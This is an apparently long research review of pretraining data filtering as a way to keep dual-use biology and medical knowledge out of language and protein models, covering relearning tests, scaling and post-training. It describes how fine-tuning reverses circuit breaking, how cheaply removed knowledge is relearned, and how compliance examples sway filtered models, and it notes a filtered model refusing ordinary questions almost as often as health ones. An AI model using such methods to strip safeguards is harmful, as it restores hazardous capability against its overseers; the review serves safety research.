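The four combinations show that when both stages are filtered, it matters little which of the two filters each stage uses. They don't show how much knowledge enters in pretraining proper and how much in midtraining, because every filtered model had some filter in both stages. Separating the two would require training one model with only its pretraining data filtered and another with only its midtraining data filtered.

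Document counts give a rough idea of where the relevant text is. About four-fifths of the documents that the keywords flagged were in the pretraining data. However, at a classifier threshold of 50%, the filter removed about 3.9 million documents from pretraining and 1.8 million from midtraining. Midtraining had 9% of the tokens but nearly a third of the documents most likely to contain proxy knowledge. It also came last, when the model has the least time to forget. Midtraining may therefore contribute much more than expected from its size, but documents vary in length, and counting them is a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

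Part of the answer may be fairly easy to get, because EleutherAI has published the models from before midtraining. On its page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, it recommends using the intermediate checkpoints to study the effect of filtering over the course of training. Scoring the unfiltered model before and after midtraining would show how much its score rises in that stage. The cloze test would be the better measure, because the midtraining data also contained many quiz-like examples that could raise multiple-choice scores.

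### Never learned, or only suppressed?

A model can do badly on a test either because it never learned the subject or because later training suppressed what it learned. The wrong answers look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model and watch how quickly its score rises.

If the knowledge is still in the parameters, fine-tuning only has to undo the suppression. That should take little data, and the model should also recover facts that the fine-tuning text never mentions. A model that never learned the subject has to learn each fact from the new text, so it takes longer and can't learn facts that the text neither contains nor implies. Any model can learn a subject from enough good material, so how quickly the score rises is more informative than whether it eventually does.

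O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with the unfiltered model after applying circuit breaking, a treatment that earlier work had found to be among the hardest to reverse. Circuit breaking adds small modules to several of the model's layers and trains them to leave the internal activations unchanged on harmless text. On text about the target subject, it trains them to push the activations in a direction unrelated to the original, which disrupts the processing that would lead to an answer. A variant also disturbs the activations during this training to make the suppression harder to get around.

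Filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally effective before any fine-tuning. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower on multiple choice, and the filtered models scored slightly lower on the cloze test. These tests alone gave no reason to think that one kind of model still had the knowledge and the other didn't.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both the circuit-broken and the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and those models' scores on the biology questions rose. The filtered models' scores did not improve, even after more than 10,000 steps. WikiText is an unlikely source for specialist virology, so the circuit-broken models must have retained the knowledge all along, while the filtered models had no comparable knowledge to recover.

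O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on proxy papers from the WMDP team, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This is a harder test for filtering because the papers include the sources of the WMDP questions. They report in their blog post that every model improved. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning, but the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. The paper plots these results as curves without a table of final scores, so the remaining gap can only be estimated.

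Fine-tuning improved the filtered models but did not restore them to the unfiltered level. The improvement doesn't mean that the models already had the knowledge, because the papers contain the answers to many of the questions and the models could have learned it during the test.

In the 2026 ICLR version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge with text that the filter had removed. They fine-tuned both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 150 million tokens from the 80,000 midtraining documents that the classifier had scored highest. The same amount of text from the WMDP papers raised scores more, particularly on the cloze test. But 80,000 documents is less than 2% of what the weak filter removed from midtraining, and the researchers expect the gap between the two sources to narrow if an attacker had all of the removed text.

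Slow relearning is good evidence of missing knowledge, but the filtered models may also have lacked the background that makes new papers easier to learn from, because the filter removed a lot of related biology along with its target. If so, the speed of relearning reflects both how much related biology the filter removed and whether the model knew the tested facts.

Filtering also only delays someone determined to restore the knowledge. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of what the model had seen in training, took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think collecting good text would be harder, since even the harmless proxy material took specialists to assemble. In their blog post, they call filtering "tamper-resistant" rather than robust because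 they don't expect it to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on high-quality data.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues first compared six ways to detect text about weapons. The method that used the most compute prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify each document using written rules about what counted as harmful. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, did the same job with less compute. Two other methods compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful text predicted a document. If the specialised model predicted it much better, the document was probably harmful. The two methods that used the least compute were a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and a search for names on a list.

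They had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it without refusal training answered questions from WMDP. They scored all of the methods except the name search by how well they told the two sets of answers apart, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

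$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 out of 1, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the main scan. They also tried adding a name search to flag documents and a second step that used Sonnet.

To measure the effects, they pretrained models in pairs, one on the original data and one on filtered data. Both members of a pair saw the same number of examples, because the researchers drew the filtered data from a larger pool. With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Measured against the 25% expected from guessing, the share of the score that remained was

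$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's above-chance score was therefore a third lower than the unfiltered model's, but the drop was only about 2.9 points, or roughly three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If these errors are independent, the uncertainty in the drop is about 0.6 points, and the relative loss is around 28% to 39%. The effect is very likely real, but the unfiltered model had shown little knowledge to begin with.

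The filter caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, code or prose. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some filtering thresholds and worsening at others. Removing the text lowered the score, but the researchers left fine-tuning tests to future work, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could raise the score again.

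Adding a name search to the small classifier made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier was already catching most of the documents the search would find. Adding Sonnet made the filter worse, even though Sonnet had the best F1 score. Models trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the test documents caused this result. A chatbot's answer to an exam question looks very different from a web page, so a classifier that is good at sorting one may be bad at sorting the other. They also suspect that harmful text is hard to define with written rules and easier to learn from examples.

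The way the researchers combined the classifiers may also have mattered. If Sonnet only reviewed documents that the small model had already flagged, it could clear documents but not flag new ones, and its mistakes would have put relevant text back into the corpus. That would explain why the filter became weaker, but not why the score rose above that of the unfiltered model, a rise that may be noise. The researchers read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched what they wanted to remove, but this check could only reveal false alarms, not relevant text that the filter had missed.

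### Why the effects differ in size

Anthropic's three-point drop is much smaller than the drops O'Brien and colleagues report, largely because the tests differ. Anthropic's result is for ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the fairest comparison is with the full set of biology questions, including those a model can guess. The table shows O'Brien and colleagues' results for the weak filter.

| Study | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Above-chance score lost |
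|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology, robust questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP biology, cloze test | 36.3% | 26.8% | 9.6 | 84% |

On similar tests, the two filters' relative losses are fairly close, at 33% and 42%. Their losses in points differ widely, mainly because one unfiltered model started 28 points above chance and the other only 9. The filter with the 42% loss also appears to remove 50% or 84% of a model's knowledge on other tests, so Anthropic's filter might look considerably better on a test without shortcuts.

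The studies may also differ somewhat in subject matter. Chen and colleagues filtered for four kinds of weapon and don't specify which parts of WMDP they used, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered and tested only biology.

The breadth of the filter is another likely reason. The keyword list in O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of all pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless, and had an F1 score of only 0.61 on its harder test set. Yet it was at least as effective as Anthropic's far more precise classifier. The two filters' F1 scores come from different test documents, so they aren't directly comparable. But recall probably matters more than precision for removing knowledge, because a model can still learn a widely repeated fact from the documents a filter misses. Anthropic's researchers chose a threshold at which they saw no significant loss of other abilities, but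 didn't report what share of the text it removed.

The models also differed. Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as medium-sized. A model that scores just 8.7 points above chance has probably learned mostly the most common facts in the field, which are the hardest to filter out. If so, a filter would look less effective on a weaker model, though neither group tested this.

Finally, a filtered corpus needs other text to replace what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text and, for the weak filter, also added biology text that the classifier had approved. Chen and colleagues drew new documents from a larger pool. New documents could contain relevant facts that the classifier missed, and approved biology text could teach a model facts close to the ones it is missing. Training with the weak filter gave a cloze test score 2.3 points higher than training with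 the strong one, but the difference is within the range of noise.

### Why filtering out toxic text can backfire

Two other studies from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the one behind WMDP), seem to contradict these results. As O'Brien and colleagues describe the studies, both groups filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. Both groups concluded that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

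If this were true of all harmful text, filtering out dual-use biology could make models more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They gave each model 250 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and useful answers.

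| Condition | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Request on its own | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt with examples of compliance | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| After fine-tuning the whole model | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| After fine-tuning small added modules | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model behaved better on plain requests. But it was more easily swayed by examples of compliance in the prompt, and fine-tuning on 3,900 examples left the two models about equally compliant. In the biology experiment, however, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, both when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers and after much longer fine-tuning.

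This fits the distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and propensity. A handful of examples is enough to get a model to comply, but examples of answered biology questions don't contain the answer to a new one, so a model that was never trained on the relevant fact can't copy it from them. On this view, a model may need to train on toxic text to learn to avoid toxicity, but it can be safe without learning how a pathogen spreads.

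The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. The toxicity models were about a quarter of the size of the biology models and, unlike them, had been post-trained. The toxicity tests also measured whether a model would comply, while the biology tests measured whether it could pick the right answer. A fairer comparison would remove each kind of text from the same corpus and put all the resulting models through the same post-training and attacks.

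Such an experiment could also address a concern that the biology results don't resolve. A model trained without text about biological weapons might be worse at recognising dangerous requests, and so might refuse them less often. O'Brien and colleagues could not test this with base models, which are not trained to refuse. Failing to refuse would matter most when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it.

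## Does removing the text matter more or less as models grow?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Filtering might work less well on larger models, because every filter misses some documents and larger models can learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues found that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. If a filter removes 98% of the documents on a subject, the facts in them become about 50 times rarer. By the same relation, a model about 30 times larger could learn from the remaining 2% what the smaller model needed the full set to learn.

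But an unfiltered model also learns more from the full set as it grows. If the filter leaves very little text on the subject, the filtered model can't improve as much, and the gap between the two should widen. Both effects can operate at once, and finding out which is stronger requires filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes. Researchers have now trained such models for medical text and for viral proteins.

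### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. Medicine included symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology. The retain domain included biology, the subject closest to medicine, and unrelated subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter at every model size.

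O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. had removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens, because medical text turns up in documents about other things. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

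Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They picked 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, to catch whole phrases. Labelling the entire corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which uses the context on both sides of each token.

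They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both methods made the models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less harm to their prediction of biology text.

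### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's main measure is the compute slowdown. To calculate it, they train a filtered model with some amount of compute $C$ and measure its loss, or average prediction error, on medical text. They then work out how much compute $C_b$ an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly, by interpolating between the unfiltered models they have trained. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

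$$\text{slowdown}(C) = \frac{C}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Compute grows with the square of model size in this experiment, because a model with twice the parameters also trains on twice the text. The model trained with document filtering therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal does about as well as an unfiltered one with about 22 million.

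That is smaller than the 61-million-parameter model at the bottom of the stated range, so the 7,000 figure probably comes from extrapolating the unfiltered trend beyond the models used to fit it. The slowdown from token removal is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

Both kinds of filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models. Suppose that loss on medical text falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and as $bC^{-\beta}$ with it. Setting the two losses equal gives

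$$\text{slowdown}(C) = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The slowdown grows with compute if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, meaning that extra compute improves the filtered model's medical predictions more slowly than the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with compute.

A large slowdown can correspond to a modest difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, a 20% higher loss would mean a sixfold slowdown, and twice the loss would mean a thousandfold slowdown. The slowdown can also grow while the difference in loss stays the same, because each further improvement in the unfiltered model requires more compute than the last.

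Something like this may explain a result in *DETER*, where Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on the same web corpus. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens, and measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. Filtering raised this loss by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, with no clear trend in between, so its effect on medical answers persisted in larger models but didn't increase.

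Another weakness of loss on medical text as a measure is that, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, it favours masking, which removes medical tokens from the loss during training. They therefore also gave their largest models medical questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of exam questions, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

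The models with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers to common health questions in an open-ended format. The paper's text reports a tenfold drop, while a figure caption gives up to twentyfold. One of these models attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model correctly linked it to contaminated food but named the wrong microbes.

These tests confirm that filtering removed usable knowledge at 1.8 billion parameters, but not that it removes more from larger models. Smaller unfiltered models scored too low on the questions to allow a comparison, so the evidence for a trend with model size comes from loss.

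### Mistakes in the labels

If larger models learn more from what a filter misses, the filter's accuracy should matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of more errors, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective, but further errors made little difference once the error rate was high.

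Lowering the classifier's threshold partly made up for this. The filter then catches nearly all of the medical text, along with much harmless text. Enough harmless text remains for a large model to learn the other subjects, so Rathi and Radford expect that even a poor classifier can work if the developer has enough compute. But the most aggressive filters made their models worse in every area.

Random errors are also probably less of a problem than a real classifier's errors. If a filter misses 5% of tokens at random, every fact becomes much rarer. If it misses one type of document entirely, such as forum posts in another language, the facts found there stay as common as before, and a larger model would be more likely to learn them.

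Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than using it throughout. This suggests that filtering only the midtraining data would leave much of the knowledge in place. But Rathi and Radford used the same kind of text from start to finish, whereas real midtraining data contains far more science.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues couldn't test whether a filtered model still refuses dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried them on new questions of both kinds.

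The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why filtering out toxic text has the opposite effect. Toxic remarks consist mostly of ordinary words, so a model can't recognise them as unfamiliar.

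Models trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to help with vaccine research but refuse questions about weapons needs it to make distinctions within the filtered subject. Refusal training on a heavily filtered model might make it refuse both kinds of request.

### Protein models without viruses

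Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already leave out viral data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. This made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

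In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested how the effect of such exclusions changes with model size by training protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models follow the design of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, and learn to fill in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens.

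Maiwald and colleagues compared several filters. One removed all viral proteins, which were 0.9% of the sequences. A broader one also removed non-viral proteins with similar sequences, for a total of 4.8%. They measured each model's loss on viral proteins that no model had seen, and how well its predictions ranked mutations by their measured effects, scored as a correlation where 1 is a perfect match.

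| Parameters | Increase in viral loss from removing viruses | Further increase from removing similar proteins | Change in viral mutation score from removing viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

Filtering did more damage at each step up in size, though the change in mutation score is statistically significant only for the two largest models. Loss on non-viral proteins barely changed. The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, but much more slowly. Between the smallest and largest models, the viral mutation score rose by 0.071 with filtering and 0.196 without it. The damage also grew with size on a third test, predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch.

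If a filter leaves proteins similar to viral ones in the corpus, the model can use them to make better guesses about the viral ones (see the column for similar proteins). At 150 million parameters, keeping similar proteins prevented about 14% of the increase in loss that the broader filter caused. At 3 billion, it prevented about a third. Larger models made more use of related data, but the unfiltered models gained even more from the viral data itself. These percentages are rough because each figure comes from a single training run and the broader filter removed over five times as many sequences.

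Maiwald and colleagues could look up which proteins were viral in a taxonomy database, so they missed far less than a classifier sorting web pages would. Their experiment therefore doesn't test how a filter that misses more would affect larger models.

Most of the damage was also in one family of viruses, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, it accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in viral loss in the 3-billion-parameter model. The unfiltered models predicted this family best. For mutations, it was the only family in which the researchers could be confident of any damage.

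Unfiltered ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins, so filtering could remove little knowledge of most viral families. In the 650-million-parameter model, viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens accounted for only about 5% of the increase in loss. The upward trend with model size may therefore reflect how well models learn retroviruses more than how well they learn the viruses that most concern biosecurity experts.

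Longer training might increase the effect of filtering. The broader filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's viral loss by 0.058 at 25,000 training steps and by 0.147 at 150,000. The original ESM-2 trained for 500,000 steps.

Maiwald and colleagues cite the same upward trend in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters for GRAM, a method that confines selected knowledge to parameters that can be removed.

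### Does relearning get harder?

All of these comparisons use models straight after pretraining, so they don't show whether a removed subject gets harder to relearn as models grow.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers from PubMed, a biomedical archive, until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with unfiltered models to which they had applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the target subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, models needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after masking, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The amount needed, as a share of pretraining, fell as models grew, but it fell faster for RMU, so filtering's advantage increased with size.

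Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite trend, with their larger models needing a larger share of pretraining to recover. These models improved faster per step of fine-tuning but had more lost performance to regain.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups set their training budgets. Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on about 30 times as much text as their smallest. If relearning had taken the same number of tokens at every size, its share of the training budget would have fallen 30-fold. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same budget, so any increase in relearning tokens also increased the share.

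The table gives token counts for Maiwald and colleagues' models and for the document-filtered models that Glarou and Jaggi used as a baseline. Glarou and Jaggi ran the same kind of PubMed test as Rathi and Radford and also used about 20 tokens per parameter. The protein figures, converted from the reported compute, are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. The figures apply to the broader filter and to a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

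| Study | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 150 million | 315 billion | 262–393 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 650 million | 315 billion | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
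| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

If the protein models had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same recovery would have taken 9% to 13% of pretraining at 150 million parameters and only about 1% to 2% at 3 billion, reversing the trend. This calculation ignores the fact that models trained on less data would also have had different gaps to close, but it shows how much the share depends on the budget. The ranges for the two largest protein models also overlap, so it isn't clear that the number of tokens needed for recovery kept rising beyond 650 million parameters.

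The budgets don't explain everything, though. The number of tokens at least doubled between the protein models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters, but it fell slightly in Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models.

The PubMed test may also measure familiarity with how medical papers are written rather than medical knowledge. The filter removed about 4 billion tokens from the corpus of Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, but that model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. It can't have learned much of the missing medicine from so little text. It more likely learned how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and got no such practice before the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on factual questions instead, and the filtered models still hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens.

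If this is right, the PubMed results are weak evidence of how hard it is to restore particular facts, and even weaker evidence of how that difficulty changes with model size. The protein results are better evidence because the unfiltered models had trained on viral proteins like those in the test.

Restoring the protein models was cheap at every size. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or about 47 to 79 US dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single relearning run on the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model costs about 50 dollars. Neither estimate includes the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most of the sequences are public.

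The dollar cost of relearning the removed knowledge rises with model size even if the number of tokens doesn't, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But pretraining costs also rise, so the cost of relearning could remain a tiny fraction of what the developer spent on pretraining.

An attacker may not need all of the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their 3-billion-parameter filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between its viral mutation score and that of the original unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead.

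Black and colleagues showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral genomes excluded from its pretraining data improves some dual-use capabilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unknown how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses some of the removed documents to make relearning harder. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered corpus, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text, which adds about 2% to the compute. At 113 million parameters, a model trained this way needed three times as much PubMed text to catch up as one trained with document filtering alone. At 1.03 billion, it needed 20 times as much, with little loss of general ability. That is still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of pretraining. The test also has the same weakness as before.

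### How far the sizes reach

None of these studies of scale includes a model above 5 billion parameters, and the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment covers only one size. BLOOM, the 2022 model whose trivia scores Kandpal and colleagues examined, has 176 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. The leading companies generally don't publish the sizes of their models.

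The difference in compute is larger still. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took well over 2,000 times as much compute as Rathi and Radford's largest model, and Olmo 3 is much less capable than the best commercial systems. If the trend reversed somewhere in that range, experiments at current sizes would not show it.

Rathi and Radford consider such a reversal possible because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies in the prompt. They call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question how to extend data curation to larger models and datasets. It also notes that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain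 the model from scratch.

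## Does post-training add hazardous knowledge or only bring it out?

Most of the filtering experiments tested base models, but people mostly use models that have also been post-trained. If post-training adds much dual-use knowledge, a filter on the pretraining corpus would miss an important source of it.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that post-training adds very little knowledge. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use when talking to people.

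### What a thousand examples can show

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on just 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used no reinforcement learning. They gave the new model, LIMA, 300 test prompts and asked people to compare its answers with those of five other systems. People rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

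A thousand examples can't contain the facts needed to answer 300 varied questions, so most of the knowledge in LIMA's answers must have come from pretraining. This is good evidence that a model can become a capable assistant without learning much in post-training. But fine-tuning on millions of examples, some of them about specialist biology, could still add knowledge.

The judges also chose the answers they preferred, which were not necessarily the most accurate. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that such preferences can be misleading. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of new problems and the LIMA-trained copy 14.7%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time.

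Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and finished models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's chosen token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and safety warnings. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

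Agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fact may take up only one or two tokens of a long answer. The base model also predicts each token from the chat model's preceding text, so it could repeat a fact that the chat model learned in post-training and included earlier in the answer, and the repeats would count as agreement. Lin and colleagues did find that the base model also ranked most of the knowledge-carrying words first, but they used general questions, not questions about subjects that only the post-training data covered.

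Their other experiment avoids this problem by leaving the base models unchanged and giving them a fixed prompt with instructions and three example answers. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat post-trained versions, including Llama-2 70B's chat version. Three fixed examples can't supply the facts for a thousand different questions, so the knowledge in those answers was already in the base models.

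### Style and skills

The hypothesis covers style, skills and facts, and the evidence is strongest for style. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models on increasing numbers of maths and multi-step questions, then had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors.

Skills took more examples to learn. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500 maths problems, and accuracy on several kinds of task rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

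Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on how much information the model needs to reach a given score. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program that gets the model to that score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

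The researchers can't compute the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on its length. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three pretrained models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

Getting the best score out of a pretrained model could take a far longer program. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the program had to reach about 6 gigabytes before the model's maths score levelled off. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach. But the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the effect.

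The hypothesis does less well under a narrower definition of "superficial". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer, and finds that this isn't enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit the definition to the output layer, since knowledge elsewhere in the model also comes from pretraining. The evidence on skills therefore suggests that pretraining supplies much of what they need, but that post-training does more than change the model's style.

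Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test factual knowledge, though their method would work well for it. At about 10 bits per fact, a 4,358-bit program can hold at most about 436 facts. If a program this short let a model answer thousands more factual questions, most of the answers must already have been in the model.

### Teaching a model new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested factual knowledge directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about people, places and works from a public database. They first identified which facts the base model already knew by asking each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt and collecting 17 answers for each set. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

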